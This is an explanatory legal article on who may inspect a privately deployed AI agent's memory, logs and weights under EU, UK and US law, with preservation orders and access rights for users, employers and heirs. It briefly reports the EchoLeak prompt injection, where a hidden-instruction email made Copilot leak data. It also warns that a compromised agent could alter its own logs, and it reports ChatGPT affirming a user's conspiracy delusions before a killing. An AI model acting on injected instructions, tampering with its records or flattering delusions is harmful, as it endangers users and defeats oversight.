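# Who may lawfully inspect a privately deployed AI agent's memory, logs and weights

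## What an AI agent leaves behind and who holds it

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. It is privately deployed when a person or company runs it for their own purposes, on a provider's servers or on their own machines. Three things can help show what an agent did and why. Its memory is the information it stores in one session and can read in later ones. Its activity log records its inputs, outputs and tool calls and, if kept, its written reasoning. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the underlying model turns input into output.

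No outsider has a general right to inspect an agent's memory, logs or weights. An outsider needs the holder's consent, a contract that grants access, a statutory right or power, or a court order. Access also depends on which record is sought and who is asking. An employee in Europe may be able to get a copy of a memory file about herself under data-protection law, but the same request won't get her the weights. Police with a warrant can go to the company that stores a log, while a party to a lawsuit will usually have to ask the opposing party first.

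### What one booking leaves behind

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that reads email and books travel. An employee asks it to book a train to Lyon for a client meeting and to spend less than 200 euros.

*Memory tool*, a manual from the American developer Anthropic for customers who build on its Claude models, describes an agent's memory as a directory of files. At the start of a task, the model checks the directory and opens whatever looks relevant, and as it works it creates or edits files for next time. One file might note that an employee likes early trains. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes memories as typically inferences about the user, stored in natural language. An inspector can therefore read them without technical help, but may be reading a guess that the employee never confirmed. Some agents also store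 memory as embeddings (Navaie, *From Rights to Runtime*), which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and that nobody can read by eye.

The model can also overwrite or delete its memory files, so what an inspector finds in March may not be what the agent read in January. The log can show what the agent read, because it records a file's contents whenever the agent opens the file. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced a service that also tracks which agent and session wrote each memory, though it lets the developer redact the history.

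Next the agent searches the mailbox and opens a message from the client saying that the meeting has moved to the 14th because a colleague is in hospital. The agent needs only the date, but the model has taken in the whole message, so a full activity log contains all of it, including the detail about the colleague. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a model's log as covering the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning traces, the planned actions and the final outputs. Metadata such as timestamps and session identifiers link these records. For the Lyon trip, the log includes the fares the agent compared, whatever it wrote about choosing between them, and the call to the payment service.

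Inspectors probably want the written reasoning most, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. Logs also have gaps. If an agent's log consists of browser snapshots, it may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data-collection terms in an earlier session. The railway, the email host and the payment firm have records of their own side of the booking.

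The booking leaves no mark on the weights. The same weights can serve thousands of other customers that afternoon, and unless someone retrains the model they are the same the next day. They cannot tell anyone which train the agent booked. They bear on whether the model would do the same again with the same inputs, and on what in its internal workings led it there. (Whether weights can themselves count as personal data is a disputed point that matters mainly for access requests.)

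An inspector who has an agent's memory, log and weights may still miss the cause of its behavior. Every agent also has scaffolding, the ordinary code around the model that assembles its inputs, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Most also have a system prompt, standing instructions that the agent's builder places ahead of each user's request, such as "never book first class". Ezell and colleagues recall that in May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The users' prompts would not have explained this. Scaffolding can also cause errors that are harder to notice. If the code cuts long emails short and drops the line giving the date as the 14th, the model's log will show a sensible booking for the wrong day. The inspector would have to compare the log with the original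 email, or read the code, to find the error.

### Four arrangements

Who physically holds all this depends on how someone set the agent up. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | Memory | Activity logs | System prompt and scaffolding | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer agent on a provider's servers | Provider, under the user's account | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Company agent built on another firm's model | The company, or the model's developer if the company uses a hosted agent service | The company; often also the model's developer or a cloud firm, for a limited time | Mostly the company | The model's developer, or a cloud firm that runs the model |
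| Open-weight agent on the user's own machine | User | User, if the software keeps any | User | User, and anyone else who downloaded them |
| Agent used inside the company that developed the model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The provider of a consumer agent holds nearly all of its records, and the user controls how long most of them are kept. OpenAI keeps its ChatGPT agent's chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deletes them, and removes deleted chats and screenshots from its systems within 90 days. Regular chats in the ChatGPT Mac app also stay in the user's online account, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. The Mac may hold some data, such as chat titles, but someone who seizes it may not get the full chats.

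The company agent is the most complicated of the four, because two companies' agents can both be built on Claude and have their records stored in different places. With the memory tool described above, the customer's own software stores the files; in Anthropic's words, "Memory lives entirely in your application." Anthropic also sells Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs the agent for the customer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, that service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, unless the customer uses the self-hosted version and stores them itself.

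How long the model's developer keeps a copy varies just as much. By default, Anthropic keeps no prompts or outputs from its programming interface, except for its most capable models. It has required 30 days' retention for those since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). If the customer reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, which offer several developers' models, Amazon or Google holds the retained data, so a request to inspect it would go to them rather than to Anthropic. OpenAI by default keeps logs for monitoring abuse for up to 30 days. It separately stores what it calls application state, the data a feature needs to work, and for hosted agents it keeps that data until someone deletes it.

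Some customers negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no copy. OpenAI promises eligible business customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request, but it lists its hosted agents among the features that can still store state for these customers. Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement. Few employees would think to look for a copy in Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets organisations retrieve records of their staff's use. The transcripts it captures from sessions on employees' own machines last six years by default.

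An open-weight agent runs on a model whose developer has published the weights for download. Inspecting the weights raises no legal problem, provided the inspector knows which version the user ran and whether the user altered it. The memory and logs are harder to inspect because they are stored on a private person's or a company's computer, and they may not exist if nobody switched logging on. The developer has no copy of them to hand over.

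When a developer uses an agent in-house, the developer holds every record, and no customer or outside host has a copy. Nobody else can consent to an inspection, so an outsider needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal power that applies directly to the developer.

### Provider, deployer, controller, processor

European law classifies the parties by role, so possession alone does not determine who must answer a request. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines one pair of roles, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines another.

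Under the AI Act, a provider is a body that develops an AI system or model and offers it, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. These roles largely determine who owes regulators documentation and logs. Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A person who wants her own data asks the controller, even when the files are on the processor's disks.

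A firm can hold several of these roles at once. If the company in the travel example built the agent itself and put it into service under its own name, it is the provider of that system. It is also the deployer, because its staff use the system under its authority, and the controller of the data in the mailbox. Anthropic or OpenAI would be the provider of the underlying model and a processor for the logs it keeps on the company's behalf. A person who runs an open-weight agent at home to plan a holiday is not a deployer and is usually also outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity.

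A firm's role also depends on the customer. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company is the controller of consumers' data but a processor for business customers, who are the controllers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* likewise excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers and refers to its agreements with them instead. A provider's public privacy policy may well not cover the logs of an employee's work agent.

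Roles can shift even within one task. Navaie gives the example of a travel-booking agent whose operator is the controller for planning and booking, while the payment firm is a processor that acts on instructions. If an outside booking site then uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that stage. Navaie advises mapping the roles step by step against the actual workflow rather than relying on the contracts alone. That seems right, but few companies will have such a map ready when someone asks. In its report on agents, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, listed the difficulty of assigning these roles along the supply chain first among the new risks.

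Britain's version of the GDPR distinguishes controllers from processors, but Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act, which distinguishes providers from deployers. The United States has no general federal law that makes either distinction. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, concluded in a 2026 overview that American courts and regulators will generally look to the people and companies behind an agent, using older bodies of law such as contract, tort and the rules on computer access. A company on either side of the Atlantic cannot answer a request by saying that the agent is responsible. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, states in *Data protection and privacy risks* that organisations remain responsible for the personal information their agents use.

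### Whose interests are at stake

The most obvious objection to an inspection is privacy, including that of people other than the user. The client's colleague in hospital never used the agent and doesn't know that she appears in a log. For Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that staff can call into a group conversation, Anthropic treats messages from everyone present, including guests, as part of the transcript and as the organisation's data. Frazier and Joseph worry that an agent could also draw inaccurate or unwelcome inferences from its user's conversations with other people. A user who consents to an inspection therefore consents only for herself, though half of the log may be about other people.

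Secrecy is a separate interest, and both the developer and the deploying business have a claim to it. The developer wants to protect the weights and the methods behind them. The deploying business wants to protect its system prompt, its scaffolding and whatever its agent has read, which might include price lists or a draft merger agreement. Their interests can conflict, as when a business under suspicion is eager for an inspector to examine the model but the developer refuses.

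The public's need to find faults and their causes weighs against both. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions make it leak confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. But Ezell and colleagues observe that the public notices left out the details that would show how and why the assistant complied, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was adequate. Those details were sensitive, but other companies with similar assistants had good reason to want them.

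These interests apply to each record to different degrees, which largely explains why the law treats the records differently. Memory contains a lot of personal information and little that a model's developer would call secret. Weights are mostly the opposite, with little personal information and much that the developer would want to protect. Logs are harder to handle because a single entry can contain the business's system prompt, the client's email and the one line of reasoning that explains the error.

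### Asking the wrong party

The most common first mistake is to send the request to a party that does not hold the record, usually the model's developer. Someone with a grievance about the Lyon booking might write to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the memory is in the employer's database and the system prompt is in the employer's code. The developer may have deleted its copy of the log weeks ago or never had one. Even if it has a copy, it may be unable to find it. OpenAI (2026) warns civil litigants that it may be unable to identify an account from a name, an IP address or a phone number alone, and a company agent's account belongs to the employer in any case.

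A request to a party that holds the record can still fail if the requester should have asked someone else first. OpenAI may object to producing an opponent's data if the litigant has not exhausted attempts to get it from the opponent through discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties to a lawsuit. Anthropic takes a milder approach with government agencies, asking them to go directly to the customer where possible.

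A government request for a user's data can go to the wrong company, because one AI provider may operate through several. OpenAI (2026) serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company and most others, including British users, through an American one. Government requests must go to whichever company serves the user.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) gives prosecutors similar advice. It recommends seeking data from the business rather than its cloud provider where that is practical and does not compromise the investigation. Its reasons also apply well to AI agents' records. The provider may lack the tools to pick out one employee's data, or may hold only an encrypted version, and the business's lawyers can raise objections before anyone reads too much. The guidance recommends going to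 the provider instead when the business is essentially criminal, when nobody there can be trusted, or when a warning would give someone time to destroy the evidence. That last danger is acute for an agent's records, since the customer can often delete the transcript and the provider's copy may be due for deletion in less than 30 days.

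## Keeping the records from being deleted

A litigant who wins access to an agent's log cannot read it if the provider has already deleted it. So anyone who expects to need an agent's records has to make sure that someone keeps them, usually before establishing any right to read them.

A preservation order requires a holder to keep records it would otherwise delete, but does not by itself let anyone inspect them. It is therefore less intrusive than an access order, though someone who deleted a chat about her health may reasonably object that a company still has it.

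### Why European law favours deletion

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a controller may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Once the employee has taken her train to Lyon, her employer has little reason to keep the email about the client's colleague in hospital. Article 17 also gives that colleague a right to ask for its erasure.

Despite the right to erasure, a controller may keep data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim, or that EU or national law requires it to keep. An employer that expects a dispute over the booking can use the legal-claims exception, but it could hardly keep every log for ten years in case somebody sues. The exception for legal obligations does not cover American law, so a European company that receives a preservation order from a New York court would have to rely on the legal-claims exception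 or find another ground.

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs her data for a legal claim can require the controller to keep it even though the controller no longer needs it. Meanwhile, the controller may do little with the data except store it. An employee who thinks she was denied a promotion because of an agent's memory file could use this to freeze the file before asking for a copy. Article 18 covers only data about her, so she could not use it to freeze the system prompt or the rest of the log. The UK GDPR has equivalent rules.

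### Duties to keep logs under the AI Act

The AI Act's duty to keep logs covers only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, can change that period.

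None of these duties applies yet. Recent amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The travel-booking agent would probably never fall under them.

Six months may also be too short. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an agent security incident should contain. They warn that an attacker can compromise an agent gradually, and that the minimum period may run out before anyone notices.

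Under the EU AI Act's *Article 75a*, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can also order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. It can order deployers as well as providers to do this, and it need not open a formal investigation first. The power is not limited to high-risk systems, but it covers only systems that the Office itself supervises, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent fits that description, but the employer's travel agent doesn't because the employer built it on another company's model.

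### The American duty to preserve evidence

The United States has no general rule that a company must log what its agent does. But a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. It must then suspend any routine deletion of that evidence, which lawyers call a litigation hold. An angry letter from a client about a costly booking error could trigger the duty, and the duty would cover the agent's memory files as well as the company's emails.

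Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic records that a party should have kept are lost because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and they cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order only what is needed to cure that harm. The court may impose harsher sanctions only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. It can then tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, or enter judgment against it.

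If the travel agent deletes files while tidying up its own memory during a dispute, the employer would probably avoid the harsher sanctions as long as nobody there wanted the files deleted. It could still face the milder ones, since it could have stopped the agent from writing to memory.

The duty to preserve records falls on the parties to the dispute, and the model's developer is often not one of them. A letter asking the developer to keep its logs may have no legal force until a subpoena or court order follows. In England and Wales, as soon as litigation is in prospect, court rules require lawyers to tell their clients to preserve documents, including those that a retention policy would otherwise delete.

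### Preservation letters from the police

Under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), a U.S. government body can require a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve its existing records for 90 days, without a judge's approval. A renewed request adds another 90 days. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal process to see the records. The request doesn't cover records created later, so if the agent is still running, investigators will have to send a new request to preserve later sessions.

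In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected critics' argument that preserving someone's data this way amounts to seizing it without a warrant, partly because the account holder could still use his accounts and the government could not read the data without further legal process. Since 18 August 2026, European investigators have had a comparable tool, the European Preservation Order, which makes a service provider in another member state keep specified data for 60 days, extendable by 30.

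### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. Chat logs could show how often that happened, but OpenAI was still deleting temporary chats and those that users had removed. In January 2025 the Times and other publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, to order the company to keep all its output logs.

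Wang refused at first. She asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, but by May the company had still not told her whether it would do so without a court order. The publishers had also given her figures suggesting the deletions were substantial. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to set aside and keep all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

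OpenAI (2025) objected the next day in a letter to the judge, saying that her order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted chats would add nothing because it still had tens of billions of others. That argument assumes that people who delete their chats use ChatGPT in much the same way as people who don't.

Wang doubted this. In a second *Order* (2025), on 16 May, she declined to reconsider and returned to a hypothetical user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. A sample of the surviving chats would miss the conduct that the case was about. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete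 chats because they were infringing copyright.

The inference was reasonable but untested, and because of it a great many people lost control over whether their chats were deleted. A random sample of the chats due for deletion might have settled the question with much less loss of privacy. Wang had invited such proposals, and she later ordered a sampling exercise, but its results are blacked out in the public court filing.

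The customers affected, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), included users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses using the API without a zero-retention agreement. The order therefore covered the logs of many companies' agents. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI did not tell users about the retention until 5 June, about three weeks after it began. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang had tried to calm privacy fears at a hearing in May by saying that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public.

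OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under terms the two sides had negotiated and set out in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. By then it had held Europeans' deleted chats for more than four months. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever the users were. According to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the 20 million chats that the court later made OpenAI hand over came from the tens of billions it had preserved.

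In July 2026 the publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May order and compressed tens of billions of others so that nobody could search them. They also allege that it replaced over a million chats in an agreed sample because the originals were gone, and that it destroyed virtually all the logs from its programming interface, which would include traffic from a company's own agent. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

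A request to preserve records should specify that they stay searchable and ask the holder to confirm when deletion stopped. It also helps to limit the request to one agent's records over a few known dates, because this affects far fewer people and gives the holder little reason to object to the cost.

### Records that nobody made

A preservation order can only protect logs that exist. OpenAI said in 2025 that the preservation order it was under did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because it had no logs of theirs to keep. If the company that runs the agent keeps no log either, an inspector may have only the records of the railway, the email host and the payment firm. Temporary chats are easier to preserve because OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days before deleting them.

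Zero retention is generally lawful, and it protects people like the colleague in hospital. But if a company switches to it after a dispute has become foreseeable, an American court could treat the switch as a failure to preserve evidence. Once the AI Act's logging duties take effect, the developer's zero retention will not excuse a company running a high-risk agent for having no logs under its own control.

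### What ordinary logs leave out

A company can keep all its logs and still be unable to reconstruct what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act's logging articles do not require specific fields for tool calls, memory changes or task handoffs between agents.

The most serious gap is often the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step. It includes the system prompt, the memory files the agent has opened, earlier messages and any web pages or emails. A log might record only that the agent opened an email. If that email contained hidden instructions and someone has since deleted it, the log won't show what influenced the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving as much of the context as possible at every step, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

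Memory needs similar treatment because the agent can rewrite it. They recommend recording every read and write, and keeping a full copy of any memory the agent can change. Recording a version number is enough only for versioned memory that the agent cannot change. They would also save the model's written reasoning. Some developers show customers only a summary of that reasoning, so the company's own log may not contain the full text.

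Their list of what to record omits the model version. That seems a mistake, because a customer's software may request a model by a general name that the developer later points at a newer version. A log with only the general name does not show which weights were running on the day in question.

A log should also show whether a human approved a payment or the agent made it alone, and whose permissions the agent was using, but some logs omit this. Some web browsing logs record only that something clicked on a certain part of the screen, which is little use if the page has since changed and nobody can tell which button was there.

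Recording all this is expensive and conflicts with the GDPR's requirement to collect no more personal data than necessary. Pustozerova and colleagues do not settle how to balance these concerns. They also warn that a compromised agent may tamper with its own logs, which is a good reason to store them where the agent cannot write.

### Freezing the records without reading them

Nobody has to read an agent's records in order to freeze them. The sensible order is to begin with whatever will disappear first.

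1. Suspend the agent without ending its session, and save the state of the running program, since the current context may vanish when the session closes. Don't ask the agent what happened. The question would add to the record and might lead it to change its memory.
2. Switch off automatic deletion, log compression and the agent's permission to write to memory. Block deletion by users as well.
3. Write the same day to everyone else who holds records, starting with whoever deletes soonest. Give the account, the dates and the types of record, and ask for written confirmation.
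4. Copy the memory with its version history, the logs for the relevant dates, the system prompt, the scaffolding and the agent's permissions. Select by account and date, which requires no reading.
5. Note the exact version of the model. If its weights are open, keep a copy of the file. Otherwise ask the developer to keep that version, which it can do without showing the weights to anyone.
6. Compute a hash of each file, a short string that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes the file, and give the list to someone independent.
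7. Encrypt the copies, limit who has the key and set a date for deciding whether to keep them. The company can then restart the agent with a separate copy of its memory.

A badly handled freeze usually leaves signs. If the preserved memory files have modification dates later than the freeze, something kept writing to them. An entry that mentions the complaint is especially worrying, because the agent may have picked up the company's account of events. An inspector should also check whether the model version in the preserved settings matches the one in use on the day of the incident. If the developer updated the model in between, running the task again would test a different model, and a different result would be weak evidence about the original error.

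Gaps in the session numbers need an explanation, and so does a payment that appears in the bank's records but not in the agent's log. The explanation may be innocent. Clocks on different servers can differ enough that a payment appears to come before the instruction that caused it, so whoever makes the copies should write down what each system's clock showed at the time.

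## Access by users, employers, heirs and others named in the records

The person described in the records often has the easiest access to them. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she can ask a controller whether it holds personal data about her and, if it does, demand a copy. The controller has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complicated, and the first copy is free. She doesn't have to give a reason. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even if he wanted it for a claim against the dentist. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting controllers refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Employers in disputes with former staff would be tempted to use that exception.

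### Users

The employee who booked the train to Lyon would send her request to her employer. She can ask for the memory entry about early trains even though it is only the agent's guess. In *Nowak* (2017), which concerned an examiner's comments on a candidate's script, the Court of Justice held that opinions about a person can be that person's personal data. She can also ask for her prompts and any written reasoning that discusses her. Her right of access doesn't cover the system prompt, because it is not about her, and it probably doesn't cover the comparison of fares for the same reason.

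In a 2023 case involving the Austrian credit agency CRIF, the Court of Justice said that the copy must be faithful and intelligible. The controller may have to hand over a whole document if an extract would make no sense on its own. An employer that stores its agent's memory as embeddings therefore probably could not answer a request with a list of numbers.

*Pankki S* (2023) is the closest precedent on logs. A customer of a Finnish bank, who had also worked there, wanted to know who had looked at his account. The Court of Justice gave him a right to the dates and purposes of the searches, but normally not to the names of staff who were following instructions. The employee could similarly ask when the agent opened her file and for what task. She could also ask which outside companies, such as the railway and the payment firm, received her data.

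A consumer who wants an agent's records asks its provider, and may not need a formal request. ChatGPT users can export their conversation history and account information from the settings menu, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, an outside analysis of OpenAI's terms. A formal request is still useful for anything the export leaves out.

The nearest American equivalent is California's Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents, including employees, a right to know what a business has collected about them. The business has 45 days to answer and can take another 45. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right also covers inferences a business draws about a person, which should include those generated by an agent. But the law applies only to for-profit businesses that are fairly large or trade heavily in personal data. Most Americans in other states have no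 comparable right against an employer.

### People whose emails the agent has read

The client's colleague in hospital has the same Article 15 right against the employer as the employee does, but she has probably never heard of the employer's agent. Article 14 generally requires a controller to tell people when it has obtained their data from someone else, with an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. Many companies will rely on that exception for people mentioned in passing in an email. If she does find out about the agent, giving her name, the client's firm and a rough date would help the employer search for her data.

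If someone's holiday-planning agent reads about a friend's illness, the friend would have no GDPR claim against that person, because of the household exemption. The Court of Justice reads that exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court refused to apply it to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street, and it would be unlikely to apply it to a landlord whose agent vets tenants.

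The exemption doesn't protect the company that supplies the agent. If the friend used ChatGPT, the colleague could send her request to OpenAI's Irish company, the controller for EU users. It would probably fail, because she has no account there and the company would have to search other people's private conversations for her name. Under Article 11, a controller that cannot identify someone in its data need not collect more information to do so, but it must consider any information that person supplies.

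In the United States, a person in her position would usually have to sue, but a court can act quickly if there is danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to bar him from his account and make OpenAI check that he had not opened others. Four days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the account to stay locked and said that OpenAI must provide copies of the man's chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Few people an agent has only read about could show such urgency.

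### Why valid requests fail

A controller with reasonable doubts about who is asking can demand proof of identity. A user who can log in can prove this easily. A lawyer or relative asking on her behalf must provide more, and OpenAI requires her signed written permission, according to ConductAtlas. The controller shouldn't ask for a passport if a message from the account's email address would be enough.

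Other people's data complicates access more, because under Article 15(4) a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others. That justifies masking the colleague's hospital stay in the Lyon log, but rarely withholding the whole log. Someone refused outright on this ground should ask for a redacted copy. Redaction works less well on a memory entry such as "Anna avoids travelling with Marc", which is about both people. If Marc asks for it, the employer has to weigh his interest in seeing it against Anna's interest in privacy. British law similarly requires the controller to consider whether Anna has consented, or whether it would be reasonable to disclose the entry without her consent.

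A request can also reach a company that is only a processor. For example, OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* tells people who want to delete an account in a business workspace to contact their organisation. Employees who want a copy of a work agent's log should also start with their employer. If the only log is on the developer's servers, the employer must still answer the request, and its contract with the developer must require the developer to help.

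Even then, she may not get the log, because a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days may delete it while the employer is still within its month to reply. She should therefore invoke Article 18 in the same letter and ask the employer to have the developer keep the log. In Britain, an employer commits an offence if it receives a request and then erases data to avoid handing it over.

Employers could avoid much of this by keeping a register, as Navaie recommends, of every tool an agent can call, what data the tool receives and how people can exercise their rights over that data. With such a register, an employer could trace the colleague's details in an afternoon.

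### Employers

A company that runs an agent for its staff can usually read what they tell it. In Europe, whether it may lawfully do so depends largely on *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week, printed 45 pages of them, including intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him.

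By eleven votes to six, the judges found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. He knew about the ban, but nobody had told him beforehand that the company might read the messages themselves. The judgment tells national courts what to examine in such cases:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began;
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
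- whether it had a legitimate reason, which must be weightier for reading content than for checking when and to whom someone wrote;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
- what safeguards the employee had, especially against the employer reading content without warning.

Under these tests, an employer that has warned its staff can probably read the log of one suspicious payment. It would struggle to justify searching six months of everyone's conversations for complaints about a manager. Memory files are harder to assess because they may hold conclusions about an employee's health or temper that she never wrote down, and a warning that the company "may monitor messages" would hardly lead her to expect that. The employer also needs a lawful basis under the GDPR, and an employee's consent is usually a poor one because she can't easily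 refuse. In Germany the works council, the staff's elected body, generally has a say over any technology that can monitor employees.

American employers have much more freedom. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that an employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages on the company's email system, even though the company had allegedly promised not to use such messages against staff. That is close to the opposite of *Bărbulescu*. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts unauthorised access to stored messages but exempts access that the service provider authorises, which helps an employer that runs its own system. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring when someone is hired, and government employers must respect the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. But in *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's highest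 court ruled that a private company could not read emails an employee had sent to her lawyer through a personal account on its laptop. An agent with access to both a work and a personal mailbox could easily mix the two in one log.

Frazier and Joseph ask whether an agent's memories of someone should follow her to a new job. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her see the agent's inferences about her, but her separate right to take data to another service covers only data she provided, which regulators read as excluding inferences. The memories might also reveal her old employer's secrets to the new one.

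### Heirs

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He had posted videos of some of the chats, in which ChatGPT agreed that people were conspiring against him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI that December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself and that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to provide the full history.

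The bank was in a weak position to demand the chats outside a lawsuit, because Adams never used ChatGPT and her estate is therefore not the account holder's. Her legal position is closer to that of the colleague in hospital, who is described in another person's records. Only Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, could invoke the American rules on a dead user's account. She filed a separate federal suit, which a judge allowed to proceed in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

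The rules on heirs' access start from the Stored Communications Act, which forbids communications providers to disclose the contents of messages without "lawful consent" or another exception. Congress passed the Act in 1986 without saying who can consent for the dead. John Ajemian died in 2006, leaving a Yahoo email account and no will. Yahoo gave his siblings the senders, recipients and subject lines, but refused them the messages. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo, Inc.* (2017), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the siblings, as representatives of his estate, could consent for him. The court did not order Yahoo to release the messages, because a dispute about Yahoo's terms of service remained.

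Most states have chosen the opposite default. According to the Harvard Law Review's case note *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc* (2018), the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, proposed in 2014 to give estates access unless the dead person had objected. After internet companies lobbied against this, the commission issued a revised act that requires the user's consent. The note attributes that requirement to politics rather than the federal statute. The privacy case for requiring consent is still strong. An executor who opened the post used to see whatever arrived after the death, but an account can contain years of messages to doctors and lovers.

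Under California's version of the act, the estate's representative must send the company a written request, the death certificate, proof of appointment and a will or other record of the user's consent (*Probate Code section 876*). No will is necessary if the user named someone through the company's own online tool. The company can also require a court order finding, among other things, that the estate reasonably needs the messages for its administration. A family that only wants to understand a death might fail that test, though an estate with a claim against the provider has a better argument. The company then has 60 days to comply before the representative can ask a court to compel it (*Probate Code section 881*). Soelberg lived in Connecticut, which has its own version of the act.

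An agent's memory may be easier to inherit than its conversations. Unless the user objected, *California § 877* (2016) gives the estate a catalogue of the user's communications, but not their content, along with the user's other digital assets. A memory file that the agent wrote is arguably not a communication, since nobody sent it to anyone. The estate could then get the agent's summary of a person without the chats it was based on. Courts have not settled how the act applies to AI agents, and a provider would probably resist disclosure.

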